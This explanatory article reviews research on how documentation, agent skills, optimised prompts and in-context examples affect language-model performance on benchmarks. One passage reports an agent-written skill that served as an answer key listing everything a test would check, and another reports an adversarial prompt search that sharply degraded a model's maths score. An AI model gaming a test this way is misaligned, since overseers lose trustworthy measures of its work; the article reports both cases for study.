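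### Requirements that the question does not mention

Models' low scores on CL-bench do not seem to come mainly from failing to find the relevant passage in a long text. Zhong, Li and colleagues tested this explanation in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, a follow-up from July 2026. GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort scored 22.55% with the full context. They then tried twelve published methods for retrieving passages, reorganising the context or checking a draft, which scored between 19.00% and 23.33%. All twelve scores are multiples of a third of a point, which would fit a sample of 300 tasks, and with that many tasks a two-point difference could easily be chance. Still, none of the methods produced the large improvement one would expect if finding the passage were the main obstacle.

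The failures were often narrow. GPT-5.1 satisfied 76% of the individual rubrics but passed fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Tasks averaged 16.6 rubrics, so it would have passed only about 1% of them if its errors had been independent. The errors must therefore have clustered in some tasks. In 281 tasks it missed exactly one rubric, and three quarters of those misses concerned a local rule about how to respond.

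Zhong and colleagues call such rules specifications. In one of their examples, a 40,000-token context describes a stream of events, and the user asks the model to log any anomalies. The model has to notice from the content that an event number is missing. It also has to follow a rule in the context that the log entry for a missing number must contain the exact flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning", so a response that reports the gap in other words fails.

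To see how common this is, they classified every rubric in the benchmark twice, once with GPT-5.1 and once with a rule-based program, and kept a label only when the two agreed. Specifications made up 55.4% of the rubrics and content 22.6%, with the rest ambiguous. Only 23.3% of the specifications could be inferred from the user's question. The other 76.7% required the context, and 95.5% of all specifications were traceable to it. Most specifications therefore fit the definition of a missing fact, since nobody could guess the name of the flag. But a low score on CL-bench now seems to reflect missed requirements in a long document more than a failure to understand new subject matter.

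The model could find most of these obligations when told to look for them. Zhong and colleagues had it list the specifications before answering, without showing it the task's rubrics. The lists covered 94.4% of the specification rubrics and contradicted fewer than 0.5%. This measure is generous because a very long list would cover many rubrics without being penalized for irrelevant entries. The prompt also included sample lists from other tasks, which may have taught the model what graders tend to check.

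They built this step into a procedure with four stages:

1. The model lists the specifications in the context.
2. It writes a draft with the list in view.
3. It checks the draft against each entry.
4. It repairs whatever the check found.

GPT-5.1's score rose from 22.55% to 28.14%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.14% to 22.31%, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 14.14% to 19.42%. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain, because GPT-5.1 only matched its baseline when the lists were replaced with a general critique of the draft that used the same amount of computation. When the lists were shuffled between tasks, it scored below its baseline.

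A pass rate of only 28% is consistent with 94.4% coverage because a task has about nine specification rubrics on average. If omissions were independent, the list would miss at least one rubric in roughly four tasks out of ten, and the model would still have to get the content right and follow every entry on the list. The weights and the documentation were the same in both conditions, so the 5.59 points are a lower bound on the elicitation gap of the plain prompt, provided that the rules of the test allow several calls to the model.

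### The Next.js tests

Coding agents have a milder version of the same problem when software changes after their training, because they tend to write code for the older version they learned. Vercel, the company behind Next.js, used functions introduced in version 16, such as a new way of caching pages, in the tests where its agent's score rose from 53% to 100%.

An 8-kilobyte index in AGENTS.md, a file in the project's main folder that many coding agents load at the start of a session, produced the jump. The index lists the documentation files by topic, with their locations and an instruction to prefer them to what the agent remembers. It contains almost no facts about the new functions, so the agent still has to open the right file, whose contents then enter its context like any other tool result. Vercel first used 40 kilobytes of documentation text and cut it to 8 without losing any passes.

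Vercel had expected a different method, Skills, to work better. A Skill is a package of instructions and documentation that an agent can load when it decides it needs to. With a Next.js Skill installed, the pass rate stayed at 53%, and the agent never loaded the Skill in 56% of cases. After Vercel added an instruction to load it, the agent did so in more than 95% of cases, and the pass rate rose to 79%. The wording of the instruction also mattered. In one task, an agent told to load the Skill first wrote the page correctly but missed a required change to the project's configuration. It made both changes when told to explore the project before loading the Skill.

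These results involve few tasks. Vercel's percentages are all consistent with a suite of 19 tasks, so the 47-point gain would be nine tasks. Vercel also reports that an unused Skill lowered the share of runs passing the functional tests from 63% to 58% and suggests that it may have distracted the agent, but with 19 tasks that difference would be a single task. The suite was chosen to contain functions the models didn't know, so it can show whether documentation helps but is a poor estimate of how much it helps in ordinary work.

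Next.js now publishes a larger table of results, with and without the documentation pointer in AGENTS.md. A selection shows the range:

| Agent's model | Without the pointer | With the pointer |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 18% | 46% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 36% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% |

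The full table probably understates the scores of some older models, because Next.js counts a task that an agent never ran as a failure and does not rerun superseded agents when it adds tasks. Every percentage in the table fits a suite of 28 tasks, and eight of the superseded agents score exactly 75% with the documentation, which is 21 out of 28. These eight probably ran only 21 tasks and solved all of them with the documentation. If so, the documentation raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 76% to 100% of the tasks it attempted.

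The second column may also overstate the effect. According to Next.js, it shows the additional tasks that passed when agents had the documentation. None of the 38 agents in the full table does worse with the pointer than without it, though chance should make some agents lose a task occasionally. The column therefore seems to add new passes to the old ones. If so, a second round can turn a failure into a pass but never the reverse. Each round allows four attempts, so an agent that solves a task on one attempt in five has a 59% chance of passing it in one round (1 − 0.8⁴) and an 83% chance in two (1 − 0.8⁸). The second round would produce that 24-point rise even if the documentation were blank. The distortion is much smaller for tasks that the agent has almost no chance of solving unaided, which are the kind that documentation of new functions is meant to address. A cleaner design would run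 every task afresh in both conditions, so that scores could fall as well as rise.

MiniMax M2.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both started at 36%. With the documentation, MiniMax M2.7 solved three more tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved eight more, so the same text can help one agent much more than another. The top five agents in the table solve every task without the pointer, so the documentation can't raise their scores. Their models may have learned the new functions in training, or the agents may find the documentation on their own, because Next.js has included a copy in the installed package since version 16.2.

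The instructions that Next.js now writes into AGENTS.md are even shorter than Vercel's index. They contain a warning that this version of Next.js may differ from the agent's training data, and the location of the guides' folder. Next.js adds these instructions by default from version 16.3. It has also retired its Skills for framework knowledge, though it keeps others for multi-step jobs. Much of the prompt gives the agent a reason to distrust what it remembers from training, and the agent gets the facts themselves from files it opens later.

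### Context files in ordinary repositories

More than 60,000 public software projects have an AGENTS.md file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a study by a group mainly at ETH Zurich, tested the practice and found no significant improvement, so Vercel's result may not extend to every project.

Four agents attempted two sets of tasks. One was SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 real problems from 11 popular Python projects that have no context file for agents. The other was a new set of 138 tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written such a file. Each agent attempted every task once without a context file and once with a file it had generated from the project. The agents also attempted the new tasks with the developers' file. A solution counted only if it passed all the tests.

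Generated files lowered the average pass rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and by 2 points on the new tasks. Differences this large would be common if the files had no effect (p = 0.87 and p = 0.37). The files also raised the cost by 20% and 23%. The developers' files raised the pass rate by 2.4 points, which could also be chance (p = 0.21), though they did significantly better than the generated ones. A rough calculation from the p-value suggests that the true effect of a developer's file could be anywhere from a loss of one point to a gain of six. The study therefore rules out anything like Vercel's 47-point gain for these tasks, but a small benefit remains possible.

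Gloaguen and colleagues found that the agents followed the instructions in the files well, and so explored and tested more, which caused the extra cost. Project overviews, which model providers recommend including, did not help the agents solve more tasks.

Two features of the study limit how much a context file could improve the pass rate. Many of the original problem descriptions for the new tasks were too vague to test, so the researchers had a model rewrite them with precise specifications and expected behaviour. As a result, some of what a developer might explain in AGENTS.md may already have been in the task. The tests also check whether the code works, while a context file often tells an agent which tools and conventions the project uses. A file could therefore make an agent's code much more acceptable to maintainers without changing the pass rate. Gloaguen and colleagues consider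 such files useful for unusual coding practices.

### Facts the agent could not find for itself

The large gain on Next.js and the absence of one in ordinary repositories are compatible if documents help only when they contain something the agent needs and would not otherwise have. A simple model makes this precise. Suppose a task depends on one fact. Let q be the chance that the agent already knows it or finds it unaided, r the chance that it reads the document, and u the chance that it solves the task once it has the fact. Suppose also that it always fails without the fact. Then

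pass rate without the document = u · q

pass rate with the document = u · (q + (1 − q) · r)

gain = u · (1 − q) · r

The gain is zero if any of the three factors is zero. When an agent generates a context file from the repository, q should be close to 1, because the agent can reread the material it used to write the file. On CL-bench, q is nearly 0 and the text is always in the prompt, so the gain is almost equal to u, which is low because the tasks are hard to complete even with the facts.

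The model's predictions are less accurate for the Skills that Vercel tested. With the index, the agent passed 100% of the tasks, which suggests that u was about 1 and q was about 0.53. The model then predicts a pass rate of 98% with a Skill that the agent loaded in 95% of cases, but the actual rate was 79%. When the agent loaded the Skill in only 44% of cases, the predicted rate was 74% and the actual rate was 53%. Each shortfall is about four of the 19 tasks. Chance may account for part of that, but the effect of the wording suggests another reason. An agent that reads the documentation before it has looked at the project may apply it less well, so u depends on when and how the agent gets the facts.

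Comparisons between studies are weak evidence for the explanation, because CL-bench, Vercel's suite and the repository tasks differ in much more than whether the agent could have found the facts. A better test would keep the tasks and the document fixed and change only what the agent can find without it. One could delete a project's other documentation and see whether a context file that had been useless becomes valuable. If the explanation is right, the document should help more as the alternatives disappear and less as models learn its contents in training. The Next.js table fits the second prediction, since documentation that lifted Claude Sonnet 4.5 by eight tasks adds nothing for Claude Opus 5.5. However, Opus 5.5 already scores 100% without the documentation, so its score couldn't have risen.

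Unfamiliar programming languages come closer to a controlled case, because whoever invents a language knows that no training text describes it. The model can learn the syntax of the language in a CL-bench context only from the manual provided. (A grammar book serves the same purpose in translating Kalamang, a language with very little text online.) The model has already seen loops and variables in many other languages, so the manual doesn't have to explain them. GPT-5.1's score of 23.7% on new rule systems, which include these languages along with games and mathematical systems, therefore measures how well it can connect known ideas to new rules. The score would be a poor estimate of its performance on a language whose ideas were also new.

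Resemblance to a known language can also cause errors. If an invented language looks like Python but counts list positions from one, the first item of a list x is x[1] instead of x[0]. A model given this rule may still write x[0], as it would in Python. Agents make the same kind of mistake with Next.js when they fall back on the patterns of an older version. A useful manual for the invented language would start with its few differences from Python, because the model is most likely to make mistakes there and can fill in the rest.

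## Written procedures, and prompts that models write themselves

A model can have all the facts a job requires and still fail because it lacks a procedure for which steps to take, in what order, and what to check along the way. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, gave agents streamflow records from the US Geological Survey and asked which stations were at risk of flooding. Without guidance, the agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution. A written procedure raised the number of passing runs from 1 of 54 to 37 of 54. It named the agency's standard method, based on the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, and gave the exact calls to a Python library. Hydrology textbooks cover that distribution, so it was very probably in the models' training data, but the agents didn't use it here without guidance.

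In the simple model of documentation above, a missing fact lowers the chance that the agent has what it needs. A missing procedure lowers u, the chance that it succeeds once it has the facts. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of written procedures for agents, compare this difference to the distinction in psychology between knowing facts and knowing how to do something. One document often supplies both. In another SkillsBench task, agents had to analyse hedge funds' filings with the US securities regulator. The pass rate rose from zero to 68.5% when they were given a document with both facts (the addresses of the regulator's data service) and a procedure (a method for comparing filings across quarters).

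### How an agent loads a skill

An agent skill is a folder containing a procedure for one kind of task. Its main file, SKILL.md, has a name and a one-line description, then the instructions. The folder may also hold scripts, templates, reference material and worked examples. The harness first gives the agent only the names and descriptions of its skills. If a description seems to fit the task, the agent opens that skill's SKILL.md and can then read or run the other files in the folder. An agent can therefore have many skills available without filling its context window.

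Li and colleagues counted about two million published skills. In the large sample they could download, the median SKILL.md was about 1,200 tokens long, and 60% of the skills consisted of that file alone. Skills that include scripts add more than text to the configuration, because a script can do part of the work. On a cache-replay task whose skill included a ready-made script, the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 94.4%.

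### What curated skills add

SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight domains. Li and colleagues tested 18 pairs of model and harness, running each task three times without skills and three times with skills written by people who knew the field. They used automated tests to check whether each run passed. The task descriptions did not mention the skills, and the researchers rejected any skill that contained a task's filenames, constants or expected outputs.

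The mean pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. All 18 pairs improved. GLM 5.1 in OpenHands, an open-source harness, gained the most, rising from 32.7% to 58.4%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained 4.1 points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

A pair that already passes half the tasks has less room to improve than one that passes a fifth. Li and colleagues therefore also report the normalized gain, the share of the remaining failures that the skills removed:

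g = (with − without) / (1 − without)

For GPT-5.5 in OpenHands, which rose from 51.5% to 67.3%, this is

g = (0.673 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) = 0.158 / 0.485 = 32.6%

MiniMax M2.7 gained slightly more in points, from 18.1% to 34.9%, but its normalized gain was only 20.5%, so which of the two models benefited more depends on the measure. Normalized gain is also calculated as if a better prompt could have fixed every failed task. If a model can't do some tasks whatever procedure it reads, g understates how much of the achievable improvement the skills produced.

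Skills helped much more in some fields than in others:

| Domain | Tasks | Without skills | With skills | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 |

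Li and colleagues suggest that training data included fewer of the specialised scientific procedures than of the procedures for programming or mathematics. This is plausible, and it fits the finding that documentation helps most when it contains information the agent lacks. But they didn't measure what the training data covered, and with only 7 to 16 tasks per domain, a few unusual tasks could change how the domains rank.

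How much a model gained from skills also depended on the harness. With skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 60.8% of runs in Google's Gemini CLI and 52.8% in OpenHands, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.2% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands. Without skills, each model scored nearly the same in both harnesses it ran in. Part of Gemini's gap may be due to how often it opened a task's skills, which was in 90% of runs in Gemini CLI but only 54% in OpenHands. In OpenHands, it passed 69% of the runs where it opened a skill and about 34% of those where it didn't, which is almost exactly its score there without skills. These two groups of runs also contain different tasks, because the agent chooses when to open a skill. Opus 4.7 opened skills slightly more often in OpenHands than in Claude Code, so this doesn't explain its lower score in OpenHands.

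Short sets of skills seemed to work better than long ones. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points and tasks with two or three gained 19.0, but tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. The five tasks with the longest instructions gained 0.7 points on average. Li and colleagues conclude that skill writers should be concise. But tasks that need long instructions may be harder to help with, so to test this properly they would have to shorten a long skill and run the same task again.

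On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with skills. Li and colleagues read some of these runs and found agents following an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked, or using a tool they couldn't debug. The largest drop was only four runs out of 54, so some of these losses may be noise.

The average gain of 16.6 points is probably higher than an ordinary user would get. Li and colleagues looked for tasks that skills make much easier, and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also took their skills from the top quarter of a quality ranking. They had no control in which agents received irrelevant text of the same length, though such text seems unlikely to lead an agent to the right flood distribution.

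### Skills that an agent writes before trying the task

Li and colleagues tested in two sessions whether an agent benefits from writing its own procedures. In the first, an agent read the task, looked at the files it needed to understand the workflow, and wrote one or more skills. They instructed it not to solve the task. In the second, a fresh copy of the agent attempted the task with only those skills.

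| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The self-written skills lowered the scores by 8.1 to 11.5 points. To find out why, Li and colleagues read a dozen runs, mostly from cases where the conditions differed sharply. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent showed no sign of having noticed the skills. In Claude Code, the skill-writing and task sessions shared one run, and writing the skill sometimes used up effort that the task needed. On one task, the agent produced a correct file while preparing its skill, saved it in a temporary folder, and never delivered an answer.

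Some skills contained errors stated as fact. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the agent wrote that the coordinates were in millimetres and included a script that converted them. Two later runs used the script without questioning it and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept millimetres as well, which weakens this example. The clearest success was also suspicious. The agent's skill for repairing a web page was more like an answer key than a procedure, because it listed the page's faulty components and everything the test would check.

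These findings don't fully account for the loss. An agent that never opens its skills should score about the same as an agent without any, not 11 points lower. The interference between sessions happened in Claude Code, which had the smallest loss. For the other two agents, the remaining explanations are errors in the skills they did open, or some unnoticed difference between the sets of runs. Missing runs could explain at most about three points. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier version of SkillsBench in which the average loss was only 1.3 points, so the size of the effect is still very uncertain. None of the three agents gained anything, though, while all three gained 18 to 25 points from skills that people had written.

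### GEPA: revising a prompt after failures

Models write useful prompts for themselves when an algorithm lets them test the prompts. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such algorithm. It needs a set of training tasks and a way to grade the model's attempts at them, and it does not change the model's weights.

1. Pick a prompt from a pool, which at first contains only a plain starting prompt.
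2. Run the prompt on a small batch of training tasks and record the model's reasoning, tool calls and results.
3. Show a language model the prompt, the records, the scores and any text from the grader, such as a compiler's error message. The model writes a revised prompt.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same batch, and discard it if the score hasn't improved.
5. Otherwise, add it to the pool and score it on a separate validation set.

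When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

GEPA's results depend on how it chooses the prompt to revise in the first step. Suppose prompt A solves validation tasks 1, 2 and 3, and prompt B solves only task 4. A has the better average, but GEPA also keeps B because it does best on task 4. It picks A for revision three times as often as B. A revision of B may preserve whatever solved task 4. Across four benchmarks with the model Qwen3 8B, this way of choosing gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the algorithm always revised the top-scoring prompt.

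Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to improve a system that answers questions from several documents. After finding a first document, the system has to write a second search query. The starting prompt for this step was a one-line request for a query. GEPA replaced it with instructions to look for what the first search missed. For instance, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the whole region, the query should name the region. A person might put a similar procedure in a skill, but here the model worked it out from failed attempts.

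Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average from 45.2% to 54.9% and GPT-4.1 Mini's from 53.0% to 65.2%. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the weights, raised Qwen3 8B's average by 3.7 points, though it used 24,000 attempts per benchmark and GEPA used about 3,900. GEPA's gains varied widely. It improved Qwen3 8B by 20 points on the multi-document questions but by less than 2 on a test of following instructions, and GRPO beat it on competition mathematics. The prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, which means that much of their content was useful to both models.

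Agrawal and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, rewarding prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail. The search found a prompt that cut the model's score on competition mathematics from 76% to 10% by mixing trivia about honey and dolphins into otherwise complete instructions. The model usually ended its response by copying the placeholder from the format instruction instead of giving an answer.

### Do the gains hold up?

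In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) tried GEPA on two newer models that reason before answering. On 250 mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash's score rose from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 82.8% to 90.4%. They attribute DeepSeek's gain mainly to more answers that the grader could read, and Qwen's to more correct answers.

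On HotpotQA, the source of the multi-document questions, neither model improved. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Giummarra and colleagues put all the paragraphs in the prompt, so the models had no second search to learn about. The lack of improvement suggests that GEPA has little to add when the model already handles the procedure well.

They also tested SkillOpt, an algorithm that edits a skill file and keeps an edit only if it improves the score on a validation set. With Qwen3.8-27B on HotpotQA, SkillOpt raised the validation score from 0.620 to 0.776 but lowered the score on new questions by 3.2 points. An optimizer that tries many prompts on the same questions will find some that do well by luck. If none of k prompts is really better than the starting one, the best of them will still appear better by roughly

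(σ / √n) · √(2 ln k)

where n is the number of validation questions and σ is the standard deviation of the score differences between two prompts on single questions. When SkillOpt worked on mathematics with DeepSeek, σ was 0.24, n was 50 and k was 20, which gives 8.3 points. The actual validation gain was 6.0 points, and on new problems it shrank to 0.4. The formula is only a rough guide, because successive prompts resemble one another, but it shows why a gain counts only when it appears on questions the optimizer hasn't used.

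Other groups have since reported improvements on GEPA. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) presents variants that beat it in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset and score up to 11.2 points higher than the starting prompt.

### ACE: collecting lessons in a playbook

GEPA tends to produce compact prompts. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, argue that agents do better with a long list of specific lessons, which they call a playbook. Their algorithm, ACE, uses a language model in three roles:

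1. The Generator attempts a task with the current playbook in its context.
2. The Reflector reads the attempt and any feedback, and works out what helped and what went wrong.
3. The Curator writes the new lessons as short, separate entries.
4. Ordinary software adds the entries to the playbook, merges near-duplicates and keeps count of how often each entry helped or did harm.

*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) includes an entry from a later run of ACE, with the advice to take identifiers, such as an artist's number, from the results of earlier calls and never assume them. The agent had tagged this entry as helpful 166 times and never as harmful.

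Zhang and colleagues keep the entries separate because a model that rewrites a whole playbook may delete most of it. In one test of an older method, a single rewrite shrank the text from 18,282 tokens to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no playbook.

ACE was tested both with and without showing the Reflector the correct answers to the training tasks. The tests included AppWorld, a set of agent tasks in simulated applications such as email; Formula, a set of financial calculations; and FiNER, in which the model labels items in financial reports with one of 139 types. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the model in all three roles.

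| Benchmark | No playbook | ACE with correct answers | ACE without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 42.4% | 59.4% | 57.2% |
| Formula | 67.5% | 85.5% | 83.0% |
| FiNER | 70.7% | 78.3% | 71.1% |

GEPA gained only 4.0 points on AppWorld in the same study, though there Zhang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method.

A playbook can also grow so long that it lowers accuracy. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) tracked a version of ACE that could only add entries. On FiNER, validation accuracy peaked at 57.0% after 150 steps and then fell to 6.9% by step 1,000, when the playbook had 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens. In at least 90% of the final responses, the agent gave no readable answer or the wrong number of labels, so the main problem was a failure to follow the instructions for answering. Zhang and colleagues saw no such collapse when they capped the playbook at 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000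 tokens.

### Does feedback explain the difference?

The agents in SkillsBench wrote their skills without finding out whether the skills worked, while GEPA and ACE revise their text after seeing results. Feedback is the obvious explanation for their different results, and the best evidence for it comes from FiNER, where removing the correct answers shrank the gain even though the model, tasks and algorithm stayed the same. The gain fell from 7.6 points to 0.4 for DeepSeek-V3.1, from 7.5 to 4.7 for GPT-5.1, and from 7.2 to 3.1 for GPT-OSS-120B. On AppWorld, DeepSeek-V3.1 lost little without the answers, because the agent still saw whether its code ran or failed.

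How capable the model writing the lessons is seems to matter less. With the correct answers available, accuracy on FiNER still rose by 5.9 points when the weaker GPT-OSS-120B replaced the Reflector, and by 7.8 points with the stronger GPT-5.1. Deliberately bad lessons lowered accuracy below the starting level only when Zhang and colleagues injected them at every step.

ACE's 15.5-point gain on Formula without the correct answers is harder to explain, because Zhang and colleagues don't make clear what other signal the Reflector had. Perhaps a model can notice mistakes in a calculation by rereading it. If so, attempting a task and reviewing the attempt can help even when nobody grades it. The SkillsBench agents had no chance to make and review such an attempt.

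Each agent also wrote for one task, whereas GEPA and ACE write for a whole training set. The solver had to find and open the skill, while the prompts from GEPA and ACE were always in the context. GEPA uses its scores both to guide revisions and to discard prompts that don't help. Selection alone might produce some gain, for example if a model wrote twenty prompts without seeing any scores and kept the one with the best validation score.

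An experiment could separate these causes by keeping the model, the tasks and the length of the text fixed, and always placing the text in the context. One group of prompts would come from a model that had only read the training tasks. A second would come from a model that had also attempted them but seen no results, a third from one that had seen only whether it passed or failed, and a fourth from one that had seen full error messages. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* already treats pass/fail results and the results of individual tests as separate settings on AppWorld, because they lead ACE to build different playbooks. A fifth group would come from a model given feedback from other tasks. Each group would need a version with selection and a version without. The researchers would then score all the prompts on new tasks. If prompts written from mismatched feedback did as well as those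 written from real feedback, the benefit would have come from the practice or the extra text rather than the feedback.

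## Examples in the prompt: identifying a task or learning it

Solved examples show only questions and answers, not the steps a written procedure would list, so the model has to find the connection itself. Suppose a prompt contains eight film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative". A model that met many such reviews in training may need the examples only to see that it should label the next one in the same way. Now suppose the favourable reviews are labelled 7 and the others 3. The model can't have learned in training which number goes with which kind of review, so it has to get that rule from the examples.

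Brown and colleagues left open whether examples raised GPT-3's scores by helping it identify a task it had already learned or by teaching it the task. Researchers have since tried to find out by changing the examples' labels, the number of examples and the text around them.

### Random, arbitrary and flipped labels

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call the first use of examples task recognition and the second task learning. Their definition depends on the pairing of inputs with labels. A model that only recognises the task would make the same prediction if it saw the inputs and the labels in two separate lists:

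p(y | x, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)) = p(y | x, {x₁, …, xₙ}, {y₁, …, yₙ})

A model can identify the task from a list of film reviews and a separate list of the labels "positive" and "negative", but if it has to learn the task, it matters which label belongs to which review.

In 2022, Min and colleagues broke the pairing by giving the examples random labels, and performance hardly changed. This suggested that examples mostly identify a task. However, as Pan and colleagues point out, most of those experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters and prompts with 16 examples. They compared three conditions on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3 and two other families of models with up to 175 billion parameters:

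| Labels in the examples | A favourable review gets | What can help the model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "positive" | Recognition and learning |
| Random | "positive" or "negative", by chance | Recognition |
| Arbitrary | 0 in some prompts and 1 in others, but always the same within a prompt | Learning |

A model that relied on the pairing of inputs and labels could only guess when the labels were random. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above guessing after eight randomly labeled examples, but accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and prompts got longer. With arbitrary labels, extra examples helped large models a lot but small models only a little. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with arbitrary labels as with the correct ones. The gap in accuracy between correct and random labels also widened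 as models grew.

The large models still learned only a modest amount here. With two classes, there are only two ways to assign 0 and 1, so a model that knew it was sorting reviews by mood would need one labelled example to tell which was right. With four classes, there are 4! = 24 ways to assign the labels. These prompts had no instructions, so the examples also had to show what to sort by, but the model could already judge mood. Its accuracy improved less on a harder problem, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may link new labels to concepts from its training, which would be an advanced form of recognition.

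When labels are flipped, recognizing a task and learning it from the examples lead to different answers. Suppose a model normally classifies 90% of reviews correctly, and the examples and answer key then swap "positive" and "negative". The model scores 10% if it keeps the usual meanings, but can score 90% if it follows the examples. Jerry Wei and colleagues studied this conflict in 2023 and, according to Pan and colleagues, also found that larger models learned better from the pairs. They found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests, increased its reliance on the usual meanings of labels more than it improved its ability to learn new ones.

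Factors other than model size also affect whether a model follows the labels in its prompt. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) repeated the flipped-label test on eight datasets and found that models often switch back and forth between the labels' memorised meaning and the meaning given in the prompt. On film reviews, small models consistently kept to the memorised meaning, while large ones often followed the prompt. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) had already found that the abilities to identify a task and to learn one compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

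Theoretical results mostly support task recognition. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that a model can pick up a task efficiently from examples if its pretraining data is a mixture of tasks, and concluded that the model is identifying the task more than learning it. Like the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, the proof assumes the tasks were already in the training data, so it can't show what happens with a new one. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2024) take a middle position in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*.

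### Making a base model answer like an assistant

Examples can greatly change a model's answers by helping it recognize the task, even if they teach it nothing about the question. In 2023, Lin and colleagues introduced URIAL, a fixed prefix for base models, which otherwise may not answer a question at all. The prefix consists of an instruction and as few as three example exchanges between a user and an assistant. With it, a base model answers new questions much as a chat model would. Three exchanges can't contain the facts needed to answer an unrelated question about tax law, for example, so those facts must come from the weights. The prefix mainly shows the model what kind of document it is continuing and what tone and layout the answers should have.

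In 2024, Zhao and colleagues found that base models with the URIAL prefix scored lower on a conversation benchmark than versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, especially when the base model was strong. Adding carefully chosen examples narrowed the gap. Sampling settings also mattered a great deal, so what looks like a missing ability in a base model can partly come from how the software picks tokens.

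### Tens, hundreds and thousands of examples

If a model does learn from the pairs, more of them should help. In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues used longer context windows to supply hundreds or thousands of examples, a method called many-shot prompting. Performance improved both on language tasks and on other kinds of problem, though the main results came from a single model, as de Wynter (2025) notes in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*

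De Wynter's own study uses fewer examples in each prompt, from none to 100, but compares four models and several styles of prompt. The nine tasks use strings, grids and arbitrary symbols, so word meanings give little help. One task is to say whether a string of zeros and ones has an even number of zeros, and another is to say whether one string is the reverse of another. On average, accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful in a typical few-shot prompt.

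The best style of prompt for each task, averaged over the models, gave very different results:

| Task | Accuracy | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% | 50 |
| Check a vending machine's final balance | 81% | 10 |
| Decide whether the number of zeros is even | 80% | 100 |
| Decide whether one string reverses another | 61% | 100 |
| Calculate a vending machine's final balance | 16% | 5 |

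De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items, so a model that learned the rule could score at most 95%, and the first task counts as solved. Extra examples made almost no difference on the last task. A small neural network trained from scratch reached 95% on the even-zeros task, but it learned from 2,000 examples, while the language models saw at most 100.

Some of the improvement had little to do with the rule. In one maze task, average accuracy was 9% with two examples and no instructions, and 77% with 100 examples. The question has only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 9% means most responses were unusable, and the extra examples must first have taught the models how to write an answer the grader could read. Examples had the same effect on GPT-3 when it had to produce exactly one word.

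In another condition, de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words. Accuracy started low, but with enough examples it came close to the accuracy with sensible instructions, so the examples alone could convey much of the task. GPT-4o also did at least as well on average when every example had the label "no" as when the examples had both labels, which is harder to explain if the model was learning from pairs of inputs and labels. Those examples never include a "yes", so the model probably got part of the rule from the instructions or from its training. Checking for an even number of zeros is a textbook exercise, and a model can recognise it however unfamiliar the symbols are.

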